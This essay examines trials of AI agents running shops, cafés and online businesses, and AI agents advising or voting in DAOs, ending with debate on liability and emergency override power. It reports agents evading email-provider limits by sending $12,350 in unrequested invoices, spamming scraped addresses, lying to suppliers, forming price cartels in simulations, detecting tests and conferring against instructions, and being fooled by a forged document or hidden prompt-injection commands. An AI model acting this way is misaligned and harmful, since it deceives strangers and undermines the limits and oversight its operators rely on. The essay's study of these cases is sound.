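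Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Luna's blog post *On Running a Real Business* describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and taking only problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board". Its examples from one week were orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the work schedule. The SFGate reporter thought that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions, for example when they would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover from the floor, mistaking it for a loose coaster.

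These accounts can be reconciled, since Luna may have placed routine orders alone while people reviewed more important decisions, such as dismissing a worker. But a language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence. The post also goes too far in calling any failure of the shop Luna's own, because Andon Labs would lose the money and still owe the rent.

### The late worker

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believed it was the first time an AI manager had fired a person. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) brought the case to a wide audience.

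Luna had written a staff handbook months before. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), quoting Andon Labs' account, reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Someone late for three shifts in four would reach that limit after about four shifts. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. For months, Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract. Luna also told employees not to worry about being late, so some of the late arrivals may have counted as excused under the handbook.

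The decision then took several prompts from a person, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarizes Perrigo's article. A staff member at Andon Labs asked Luna to find and reread the handbook. Luna identified the pattern of lateness and recommended a formal warning. The staff member added that the worker had already received several warnings in person, and asked whether the job was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, because Luna judged that a conversation would be better.

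Andon Labs admitted that it had asked a "leading question". The case is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI manager would fire someone unprompted, and it suggests that this one would not have. Co-founder Lukas Petersson argued that a human boss would have acted much sooner. He may well be right, since SFGate reported that the worker had also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its credit card. One employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had and described the manager as "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's failure to make money.

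That leniency may not last. Anthropic blamed many of Claudius's mistakes on training that made the model eager to please. Employment Practices Solutions passes on a warning that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, which could make them more willing to fire people. The newer models that lied to suppliers in simulations are some evidence for this.

Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) describes some of its early orders in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones could spoil. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. But Mona could also do some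 office work. It advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026), and the café passed a Swedish inspection.

### Bottleneck Labs: one day, then three

Luna and Mona had months to work and people around them to correct mistakes. Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave its agents much less time and supervision. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes one of the company's trials, in which an agent took over GutCheck, an existing iPhone app with 61 users. The agent got a computer, $350, unlimited use of the model and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible, "now". After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left.

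The missing $99.50 is the price of a campaign the agent set up on a testing website. Fifty testers would try the app, with an incentive to buy it, so the agent was in effect paying people to be customers. It had first tried to advertise, but it couldn't post on Reddit or get its advertising accounts to work. It also sent unwanted emails to people who had tried test versions of the app, and changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours, ending at zero. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes model fees.

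In a more considerate approach, the agent asked the founder of a patients' group for permission to mention the app on the group's forum, and he gave it. When the website's bot check blocked the agent, the founder agreed to post the message himself.

In August 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents, each running on a different model, $300 apiece and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, and the company paid about $2,800 more in model fees. Most chose to wait and were idle for the majority of the time, including one that was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

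The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent the owners of public software projects free quality reports and tried to sell them a more thorough check. When its email provider limited how many messages it could send, it paid for a second provider, which later blocked it. To keep emailing people, it then used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599, to people who had ordered nothing. These totaled $12,350. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, sent $81 in invoices for the same reason, which brings the total to Bottleneck Labs' headline figure of $12,431.

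The Qwen agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was a "legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. The providers' limits had worked as intended, but they covered only email, and the agent treated them as an obstacle to get around. Meanwhile, the Grok agent had collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from public threads and offered to rewrite their résumés. One of them complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs once it learned what was happening, and cancelled the invoices.

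Zero revenue after three days is weak evidence that these agents can't run a business. Few people could start a company and find a paying customer in that time, and Bottleneck Labs did not test any people for comparison. Each model had only one run. Bot checks and, in the first trial, a faulty system for issuing bank cards also got in the way, and these had little to do with commercial judgment. Bottleneck Labs has a reason to publicize striking results, though it has published full records of the runs. The misconduct is better evidence than the lack of sales, because it appeared within a few days and in models from more than one developer. But the instructions stressed money and urgency and included no duty to strangers, so the same agents might behave better under an employer who set limits.

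### Businesses that report a profit

Press coverage probably makes the record look worse than it is, because failures make better stories. The best-documented success is the second phase of Project Vend. Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the vending business was doing well. However, its customers worked for a company that wanted the experiment to succeed, and Anthropic's report gives no figure for the model's fees or the hours people spent helping. Without those costs, a profitable week shows that Claudius had learned to charge more than it paid for its stock, but not that the shop could support itself.

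*Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* (Fleischmann) makes a much larger claim, about a business said to bring in half a million dollars a month. Several commenters dismissed it as fake. Even if the figure is right, revenue doesn't show how much profit the business makes, and founders who sell automation have an interest in calling their own company automatic.

Skyfall AI, a start-up in Toronto and San Francisco, has proposed a test that would avoid some of these problems. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of the company, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Its founders first tried the system on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that they want to show that AI can do all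 of a company's operational work with few people or none. They plan to use software that simulates thousands of possible decisions and predicts their effects on the business, rather than a chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

No purchase or result appears to have become public since. UNLEASH (2026) argues that the test would be too easy, because a firm that small has no middle managers to misunderstand a decision and no teams that quietly stop following a policy. That is a good reason not to generalize to large companies, but Andon Market shows that a manager with only three employees can stop following its own policy. A business with existing customers and accounts would also allow a comparison with its earlier profits, which no trial so far has allowed.

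More evidence may come from Pion, a service Andon Labs announced in September 2026 to let other people hand a business over to its agents. It began as a research preview with a waiting list. Newer models may do better. None of the trials described in detail used the models that led the simulated tests in late 2026.

### What people still did

In all these trials people did the physical work, apart from the purely online businesses. The table lists their other tasks.

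| Trial | Accounts and contracts | Spending | Stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the shop and its tools | Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler | Employees challenged false statements |
| Project Vend, second phase | As before, with more locations | A person checked every purchase | Staff stopped the onion contract and reinstated the chief executive |
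| Andon Market | Andon Labs signed the lease and employed the workers | By its own account, Luna placed many orders without approval | Staff prompted the dismissal, reviewed it and carried it out |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | The company supplied the app, bank account and computer | No approval needed | None reported before the 24 hours ended |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | The company supplied bank, payment and email accounts | No approval needed | Staff stopped two runs and cancelled the invoices |

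Someone had to arrange the lease, the employment contracts and the bank accounts for the agent because landlords and banks need to deal with a legal person. Any agent, however capable, would need this help unless the law changed or someone formed a company for it to run.

Checking purchases is different, because a better agent might not need it. In Project Vend, a person checked each purchase before the business paid, so a bad order wasted only a little time. Bottleneck Labs' staff stepped in after strangers had received the invoices, so they could cancel the charges but not prevent the annoyance. Checking every purchase in advance is slower and needs a person each time, which is practical for a few vending machines but would defeat the purpose of automating a large firm.

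### Did the agents form one firm?

Project Vend's second phase had the outward form of a company, with agents serving as chief executive, shopkeeper and merchandise designer. Pettit's theory of group agency concerns groups of people, but it can also be used to assess whether these agents settled on goals, kept to them in new situations and reconciled conflicting decisions, as Pettit expects of a group.

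They did so only in part. The business had a constant aim, and the agents could apply it to products that nobody had planned for. But Cash stated a policy of strict margins and then approved most exceptions to it. The agents gave refunds and credits instead of discounts, so their habit of pleasing customers outlasted the policy meant to restrain it. French's decision structure also requires a way to recognize the firm's own decisions, and the agents had no reliable one. Claudius announced a new chief executive because of an unsupported claim about a vote.

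Claudius and its supervisor, Cash, both liked the onion contract, but they ran on the same model, so the second approval added little independent judgment. Clothius also ran inside this system but had a separate job, and Anthropic thinks this division of labour helped. This suggests that copies of a model are more useful for dividing up work than for checking one another. A different model, or a program that rejected any sale below cost, might have made a better supervisor than Cash.

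Andon Market comes closer to a firm with a steady policy if its human staff are counted as part of it. Luna wrote the rule on lateness, a staff member remembered it, and together they eventually applied it. The handbook still existed, but Luna did not look for it until someone asked. The policy would have lapsed without that staff member, and DAOs that depend on a few developers raise the same doubt.

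## AI agents as voters and managers inside DAOs

Anthropic and Andon Labs could overrule the agents that ran their shops. An agent inside a DAO would serve thousands of token holders, most of whom seldom vote. It could summarize proposals and advise voters, cast a member's votes, or make decisions that nobody else has to approve. Most work so far concerns advice and simulated votes, and few agents have had the final say.

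The main hope is that agents will save people's attention. Buterin, quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), said that people asked to make decisions every week take part eagerly for a month and then lose interest. He wanted AI to reduce this fatigue while leaving the judgment to people. *Slaying the Dragon* describes agents that watch for votes that matter to their owner, then either alert the owner or vote according to preset preferences. It predicts that such agents would eliminate low participation.

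That prediction is too strong, because a member's agent couldn't vote with the many tokens that exchanges and lending protocols hold. But agents could reduce the largest delegates' influence by raising turnout.

### Advice

An advisory agent needs only public data. In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) describe a study in which a language model analysed proposals at KlimaDAO, an organization that deals in carbon credits, and explained its recommendations. The recommendations matched about 97 percent of the members' past decisions. Simulations suggested that such advice could raise turnout by around 40 percent, but that figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about why people abstain.

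According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026), AI advisers can also sort proposals and flag suspicious ones. A warning that a proposal's code differed from its description might have kept Tornado Cash's members from approving a malicious proposal. Members can still reject bad advice, but those who read only the adviser's summary have little basis for doing so.

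### How QOC DAO scores a proposal

Jansen and Verdot propose moving a DAO from human to automatic decisions in three steps. All three use a method called "question, option, criteria", or QOC. The question is whether to support a proposal, and the options are Yes and No. The DAO fixes its criteria in advance, such as cost or technical feasibility, and gives each a weight. Evaluators then score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion. If *w* is a criterion's weight and *e* is the average score an option gets on it, the option's total is

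Σ *w* × *e*,

summed over all the criteria. The option with the higher total wins.

At first, members score proposals themselves, and those with more voting power have more influence. The software may discard scores far from the average to guard against manipulation. In the next step, AI agents take over the scoring. Each agent represents a group with an interest in the proposal and works from a description of that group's concerns, which people write or software derives from earlier discussions. Members see the result and decide. In the final step, the agents' result is binding and nobody reviews it. At every step, the DAO publishes the scores so that rejected applicants can see what to improve.

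Suppose three agents, representing lenders, borrowers and token holders, assess Ana's request for $180,000 to check the protocol's code. On security, they score Yes at 90, 80 and 70, an average of 80.

| Criterion | Weight | Average for Yes | Average for No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Cost | 30 | 35 | 85 |
| Fit with the DAO's mission | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6,250** | **5,050** |

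Ana gets her money, but if the DAO had given cost a weight of 50 and security 30, No would have won by 6,150 to 5,350 with the same scores from every agent. The people who set the weights can therefore decide close cases before anyone submits a proposal. The people who choose which groups get an agent can too, since a second agent for token holders would pull every average towards that group's views.

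QOC computes the decision on a proposal from the reasons, so it avoids the discursive dilemma, in which majorities accept the reasons for a grant but reject the grant itself. Decisions on different proposals can still conflict, because the agents might approve two grants when the DAO can afford only one.

### The test on PowerDAO

Jansen and Verdot had three OpenAI models apply the method to 102 proposals that PowerDAO's members had voted on between December 2023 and September 2025. They also gave each model penalty points for its errors, one for rejecting a proposal the DAO had accepted and ten for approving one the DAO had rejected. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation for programs that ignore the proposals.

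| Evaluator | Proposals approved | Agreement with the DAO | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 67% | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 55% | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52% | 76 |
| Approve everything | 102 | 69% | 320 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 31% | 70 |

A program that approves every proposal matched the DAO's decisions more often than any of the models did. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5's caution may be preferable where wrong approvals are especially harmful, but by their measure a program that rejects every proposal scores better than GPT-5.

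The models' scores were somewhat informative. The DAO had accepted 24 of the 27 proposals that GPT-5 approved, or 89 percent, compared with 69 percent of all proposals. GPT-5 may also have been right to reject some proposals that the members accepted, but a comparison with past votes can't show this. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agents represented their groups, because nobody asked the groups. Jansen and Verdot leave live deployment to future research, so a DAO that runs on this method is still hypothetical.

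### Voting in a member's place

In February 2026 Buterin proposed "personal governance agents", private language models that learn from a person's own writing. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he thought ordinary delegation disempowers people because they lose ongoing influence once they hand over their votes. He called the idea of AI becoming the government dystopian. His plan would give each member a separate agent instead of putting one system in charge of everyone.

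The largest test of an AI voter used a single agent with no owner. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. The agent read each proposal, the forum debate, the running vote count and the results of similar proposals, then chose the option it judged best for the organization's long-term growth. It picked the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average regular voter.

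Most of these votes were easy to predict because the winning option received 94 percent of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winner received 60 percent or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54 percent of the time. Seeing the debate and the vote count made little difference overall, since the agent still matched the outcome 91.7 percent of the time without them.

On average, 67 percent of voters in the contested votes agreed with the agent, but they held only 45 percent of the voting power. Some of the agent's "errors" may therefore have been cases where large holders outvoted everyone else.

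Capponi and colleagues also checked whether token prices rose after decisions the agent supported. Prices rose about half the time or less, much as they did after the DAOs' own decisions. The researchers take this as a sign of economically sound judgment. But the agent and the DAOs nearly always chose the same option, so the two sets of figures could hardly have differed much.

A personal agent should vote as its owner would, even on the losing side, so how often its votes match the outcome is a poor test. No published study appears to have compared AI delegates' votes with those of the people they represent. Such a study would have to concentrate on contested proposals. If nine proposals in ten are uncontroversial, an agent that matches its owner on all of those but on only half of the rest, which is no better than chance, would still agree with its owner 95 percent of the time.

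### Botto

Botto is an AI system that makes art under the direction of a DAO. It had earned millions of dollars from sales by June 2026, according to *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026). *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026) describes the weekly process. Botto generates up to 70,000 images, and a "taste model" that has learned from earlier votes picks 350 of them. Members vote on these, and Botto auctions the winner as a unique digital token. The votes then influence the next images and shortlist.

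Members do choose among Botto's images, but they see only a small share of them. In 2022 Botto made about 4,000 images a week, so a shortlist of 350 showed members almost 9 percent. Now the shortlist can include as little as half a percent. Botto's designers limit how much a single voter can influence the taste model, and they add unexpected images so that the style doesn't narrow too quickly.

Every thirteenth week, Botto's taste model replaces the vote. It searches the millions of images Botto has made and selects the one that best fits the previous twelve winners. The AI has the final say that week, though over a picture rather than a budget. Botto doesn't fully disclose how the model scores the candidates.

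The DAO makes its other decisions by public vote on Snapshot, where members' votes are weighted by the tokens they have locked up. The weekly art vote uses separate points, which people can earn by locking up tokens or just by logging in. That vote takes place inside Botto's own app, where outsiders can't check the count.

Yu and Wohl, who relied on Botto's own documentation, don't discuss who carries out the decisions made on Snapshot or who holds the keys to the treasury. Botto is therefore good evidence that people and a model can share creative choices over several years, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI can manage a DAO's money.

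### Who holds the keys

ai16z, a DAO launched on Solana in October 2024, presented itself as an investment fund run by an AI agent modelled on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Token holders could give the agent investment tips, and it was supposed to give more weight to people whose earlier tips had done well. But the fund started on daos.fun, a platform on which the person who creates a fund manages the money it raises. An agent can be the public face of such a fund, and even choose its investments, while a person keeps the power to refuse.

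Algithami (2026) stresses in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that whoever holds an account's private key controls its assets, and that mistakes are normally final. Ailve DAO, a prototype described in *Slaying the Dragon*, gives this control to its software agent, which analyses proposals, votes on them and pays out funds. A more cautious design could give an agent one of several keys, or a key that expires and has a spending limit.

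Members also need to know what they are trusting. Anyone can check that a smart contract counted the votes correctly, because the same votes always give the same result. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider compares less predictable ways of deciding to a judge's rulings. He had assumed that online communities need predictable software at their foundation, but progress in AI agents has made him reluctantly doubt it.

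An AI judge would be hard to audit. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can prove that a simple rule-based program meets its specification, but current methods can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small for a model today. Special hardware can certify which program ran, but not that its decision was good. Common standards are also at an early stage, as only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents were final.

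### Outside change, inattention and hostile text

*Slaying the Dragon* warns that agents may miss changes in the wider economy and that their owners may stop following events. These dangers can leave an agent acting on outdated instructions. Suppose that, while markets are calm, a member tells an agent to support higher lending limits. When markets become volatile, the agent keeps voting for more risk, and the member doesn't notice because they got the agent to avoid reading proposals. Instructions that expire every few months would help, but renewing them would take some of the attention the agent was supposed to save.

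An agent can be manipulated through what it reads even if its instructions are up to date. Attackers can hide commands in a document, a technique called prompt injection, and a DAO's agents must constantly read text from strangers. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* quotes Buterin's prediction that if an AI allocated funding, people would plant such commands "in as many places as they can". He was responding to a demonstration that attackers could exploit ChatGPT once it was connected to outside tools. Reporters needed even less technical skill to fool Anthropic's AI chief executive with a forged board document.

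Using several agents gives QOC DAO limited protection if they all run on the same model. A hidden line that gets one agent to score Yes at 100 on every criterion will probably work on the others. The check for unusual scores wouldn't catch this, because it looks for scores far from the average, and the agents' scores would all be the same.

Personal agents have a similar weakness if most members choose the same model. An attacker who wants 400,000 votes normally has to buy or borrow the tokens. With a command hidden in a proposal, the attacker could, if it worked, get other people's agents to cast those votes without acquiring any tokens. This would be harder if members used different models, and a veto or a timelock would still give people a chance to stop the payment.

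*Slaying the Dragon* also warns that AI could concentrate power again. If one team builds the system that ranks proposals or sets voting weights, without members' supervision, that team gains influence that token holdings would not show. The chapter recommends open standards for agents, including a proposed Ethereum standard with public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. Members could then see which agent had acted and what others thought of it, but they would still have to judge whether it had served them well.

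## Arguments over what these cases show about AI-run institutions

How far the lessons of DAOs and the trial shops apply to AI-run institutions, where AI agents would hold most of the positions, depends on what caused the failures. AI agents can easily act as fast as a DAO and leave no one accountable for mistakes, but they need not be as rigid as its code.

### Speed and responsibility

Both kinds of institution can act faster than people can review. Knight Capital's router did its damage in about 45 minutes, and Bottleneck Labs' agents had billed strangers before the staff noticed. The problem can be worse with AI agents than with DAOs, whose members usually have days or weeks to read a proposal before a smart contract executes it. An AI agent can choose an action and carry it out within seconds, which leaves people no time to review it unless someone builds in a delay.

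The comparison is weaker for responsibility. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2026) identifies accountability as the area where DAOs differ most from ordinary companies, and the lawsuits over Ooki and bZx support this. But the difficulty there arose because the founders had avoided registering a company, whereas nobody doubted that Andon Labs would owe the rent on its AI-run shop. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* argues that businesses without human managers need not disrupt existing rules if officials can trace them, because legal persons still hold the ultimate authority. A program that another program creates without human instruction is a harder case, since it may have no obvious owner.

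According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system currently has legal personhood, and the usual legal approach is to trace each action an AI system takes to a legal person, and through that person to identifiable humans.

### List's parallel and his licensing rule

Christian List doubts that tracing actions back to people will always be enough to assign responsibility. He regards organized groups as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He argues that both kinds can leave a "responsibility gap", in which an agent does something a person would have been responsible for, but nobody is fully responsible for it.

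List's example of a gap, taken from Pettit, is the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would have held the company itself responsible. He expects similar gaps with AI, even where developers, owners and regulators have all been careful.

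List considers an entity fit to bear responsibility if it can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or its legal representatives take on full responsibility, backed by assets or insurance. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability, under which owners pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong.

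Current agents probably don't meet the first condition. In a simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then formed cartels anyway. For now, List's rule would have to rely mostly on the transfer of liability. That requires setting money aside in advance, so that victims don't have to depend on a compensation plan like bZx's.

Transferred liability can also be unfair. List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who objects to blaming an officer for what an autonomous weapon did outside the officer's control. The objection is weaker in business, where owners choose to use the agent, keep the profits and can buy insurance. It is stronger when an employee is made personally liable just because their name is on a form.

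List also points out that people make up a group agent but only build and start an AI system. A company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may carry on after everyone has left. DAOs fall in between, since their contracts keep running but their policies change only when people vote.

### Rigid code and flexible agents

Critics of the comparison can argue that many DAO failures came from fixed rules. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* contrasts management's discretion with smart contracts that execute automatically, and names automated failures as the resulting risk. In Maker's zero-bid auctions, for example, a competent AI agent could have noticed that almost nobody was bidding and postponed them.

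This is a good reason not to expect that same failure again, but it doesn't apply to all the others. A more flexible program could not have made anyone want Terra's currency. Knight's staff had the flexibility they needed but still didn't know which program was at fault. At Term Finance, the attacker had the votes, so an agent that obeyed the DAO's legitimate decisions might also have handed over the money.

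Flexibility also causes failures that a simple contract avoids. Anthropic's AI chief executive could be persuaded by a forged board document, and Andon Market's agent drifted from its own rule on lateness.

These trials provide less evidence that agents pursue aims of their own. The Qwen agent that got around its email limits was still trying to make money, as its instructions required. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that agents in its political research sometimes detect a test and confer with one another when they aren't supposed to. This means that instructions don't reliably restrain agents, though the behavior doesn't amount to a hidden goal. *The Cognitive Penalty* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion from Syrnikov and colleagues that prohibitions given only in a prompt "do not bind under optimization pressure".

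List describes a trade-off between two ways of designing a system. Programming moral constraints into it makes its compliance easier to verify, but it is extremely hard to write down everything that matters. Training it on examples may capture human judgment better but makes its reliability harder to check in advance.

An institution can use both. Suppose a payment contract lets a shop's agent spend $2,000 a week and only people can raise the limit. A supplier might talk the agent into a foolish order, but the shop can't lose more than $2,000 that way in a week. The limit has to cover what the institution wants to protect, which the Qwen agent's email limits did not. Such limits will still cause some of the failures of rigid code, for example when a real emergency calls for $3,000.

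### Institutions that need people

DAOs also had human voters with money at stake, and people did much of the work. Hsieh observes in *Are decentralised platforms really about to deliver a world without bosses?* that most DAOs still rely on human judgment and outside platforms. A critic can conclude that their record is about people using software, so it offers little evidence about institutions without people.

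Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to think this difference makes AI-run institutions more dangerous. They argue that economies and states serve people partly through explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need human labour and cooperation. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse an order. If AI replaces the workers, officials and soldiers, both kinds of control weaken, even if no AI system plots against anyone. Firms and states that keep people in charge may also lose out to rivals that don't.

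This informal check appears on a small scale in the cases. A clerk at Andon Market ignored instructions that would have left the shop floor unattended. The companies running Neutron's computers stopped the network during a takeover, and Ethereum's operators could have refused the 2016 fork. They could all intervene without an emergency key because the systems could not run without their work. An owner who automated their jobs would remove that check, even without intending to.

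Relying on people doesn't ensure that an institution behaves well, though. Terraform had employees, and its investors still lost billions. Staff can also resist legitimate control. When the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the company's employees and its investor Microsoft forced the board to take him back. A board that dismissed an AI chief executive would not face a threat of mass resignation from AI staff, so automation could strengthen some formal powers while removing informal ones.

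Kulveit and colleagues also describe whole societies over a long period. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A single shop managed by an agent still depends on people because it needs a landlord, a bank and paying customers.

### Patel's firm of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects automation to make firms much better at what they do. He assumes AI can do basically anything a person can, so a company could copy its best engineer a million times, or replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would absorb what every copy learned. He gives a 25 percent chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

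A principal-agent problem arises when people hired to serve someone else's interests pursue their own. Patel thinks this problem would disappear inside an automated firm, because every manager would share one aim. But it would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, since the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

However, copies of a model can share its mistakes, as with the onion contract at Anthropic's shop. Suppose a reviewer misses a bad contract 20 percent of the time. Ten reviewers whose errors are independent would all miss it about once in ten million cases, but ten copies that make the same errors would all miss it 20 percent of the time. Sharing knowledge would help the copies avoid repeating a mistake only if at least one of them had recognized it.

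Patel relies on markets to correct the firm from outside, since a firm whose internal plans are wrong will eventually lose money. This should work against waste, such as Claudius's metal cubes, but it works poorly against profitable conduct, such as the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. The correction can also come too late, as it did for TerraUSD's holders, who trusted the coin until the week it collapsed.

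### What each view implies for override power

Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight boards and elections to survive in form while losing real control. Their argument suggests that override power would weaken in the same way, remaining available but becoming too damaging to use. A company that still has experienced staff can switch off its agents and work by hand for a week. Once those staff have left, switching off the agents means closing the company and losing customers to competitors that keep running.

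Patel does not discuss emergency powers, but his firm would be easy to stop in one sense, because a single order could reach every copy at once. The shareholders would struggle to know when to give that order. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes companies with a human board and effectively no human managers. Such a board could dismiss the AI management, but nobody inside the company could give the board an independent account of what the AI had done.

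Patel and Kulveit and colleagues agree that owning a key is not enough, but they disagree about competition. Patel argues that competition keeps automated firms useful to customers, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that it puts firms at a disadvantage if they take time to let people review decisions.

These cases don't settle whether people will keep the power to overrule automated institutions. Arbitrum's council has used its power repeatedly, so that power doesn't seem to be declining, but the network gave up little when the council froze a thief's account. Bottleneck Labs stopped two agents, but they had earned nothing from customers. A better test would be whether owners stop an agent that is making them a lot of money by harming someone else, and none of the real trials has produced such a case. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI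 makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Regulators could also track how often people overrule the agents and what they give up by doing so.

### Rules proposed in 2026

Some recent proposals start from the record of DAOs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that vote-buying, powerful delegates and low turnout would carry over to any attempt to govern AI through a DAO. It also describes a problem that most DAOs don't have. Members might vote on how to train a model, but the training happens on computers outside the blockchain, and there is no mature way to verify that the developers followed the vote.

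Ballandies and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a DAO's public, verifiable rules could let people work with AI without giving up autonomy or accountability. The voting records suggest that public rules are not enough, since few members use the information.

Xia and colleagues would limit AI agents to a fixed fraction of a DAO's total voting power, and note that no DAO enforces such a limit. Agents could still outvote people under this limit when turnout is low. If people voted with 4.3 percent of all tokens, the turnout in the median DAO, agents limited to 20 percent could outvote them by more than four to one. A limit on the agents' share of votes cast would avoid this. But either limit would require a way to tell which accounts belong to agents, and the agents' owners would have a reason to hide this.

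*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed design, which uses smart contracts to divide power in a society of agents with different owners. The agents vote on working rules and write them as contracts, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge the results and can penalize an agent's owner. Only people can change the founding contracts or settings such as minimum quorums and the thresholds for automatic freezes. This restriction would fix the weakness at Term Finance, where a proposal could switch off its own delay. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same division of power and gives human administrators "circuit breakers".

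Ruan and Zhang claim that a compliance check makes it impossible for agents to pass an unconstitutional rule. The Tornado Cash case gives reason to doubt this, because its members approved a proposal whose code hid a way to replace itself. A check can reject only the violations it detects, and in AgentCity an agent also translates the agreed text into code, a step that can introduce a wrong address or a hidden feature.

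One argument is that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society will act as people intend. The simulated cartels are evidence against this, because each agent pursued profit as instructed and together they raised prices for customers. An owner who gains from a cartel has little reason to correct the agent, so people outside the cartel need some way to object.

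### Who should hold the emergency keys

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) offers the best evidence on emergency keys, though all of it comes from blockchains. It examines 52 interventions in detail. Small groups of key holders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. The average success score was 54 percent for councils and 38 percent for key holders, but the council average is based on nine cases. Votes averaged 88 percent, but there were only five cases, and several concerned recovering money that someone had already frozen.

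Their model gives each arrangement an expected cost of

*C* + Σ *p*(*TD* + *B*),

where *C* is the standing cost of concentrating power, *p* the probability of each type of incident, *T* the time to contain it, *D* the damage per unit of time and *B* the disruption that the intervention causes. Suppose that an AI-run firm has a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that costs $2 million an hour, and leave *B* aside. Key holders who take half an hour would let through an expected $100,000 a year, a council that takes 75 minutes $250,000, and a three-day vote $14.4 million. The council is the better choice if avoiding a smaller, more powerful group is worth at least $150,000 a year. Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can measure that value with much confidence.

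If the damage came ten times faster, the council's disadvantage would grow to $1.5 million. Faster agents strengthen the case for giving power to fewer people, or to none. At Knight's speed, even a council that took an hour would have acted after the trading was over. The first stop therefore has to be automatic, and people can then decide what happens next.

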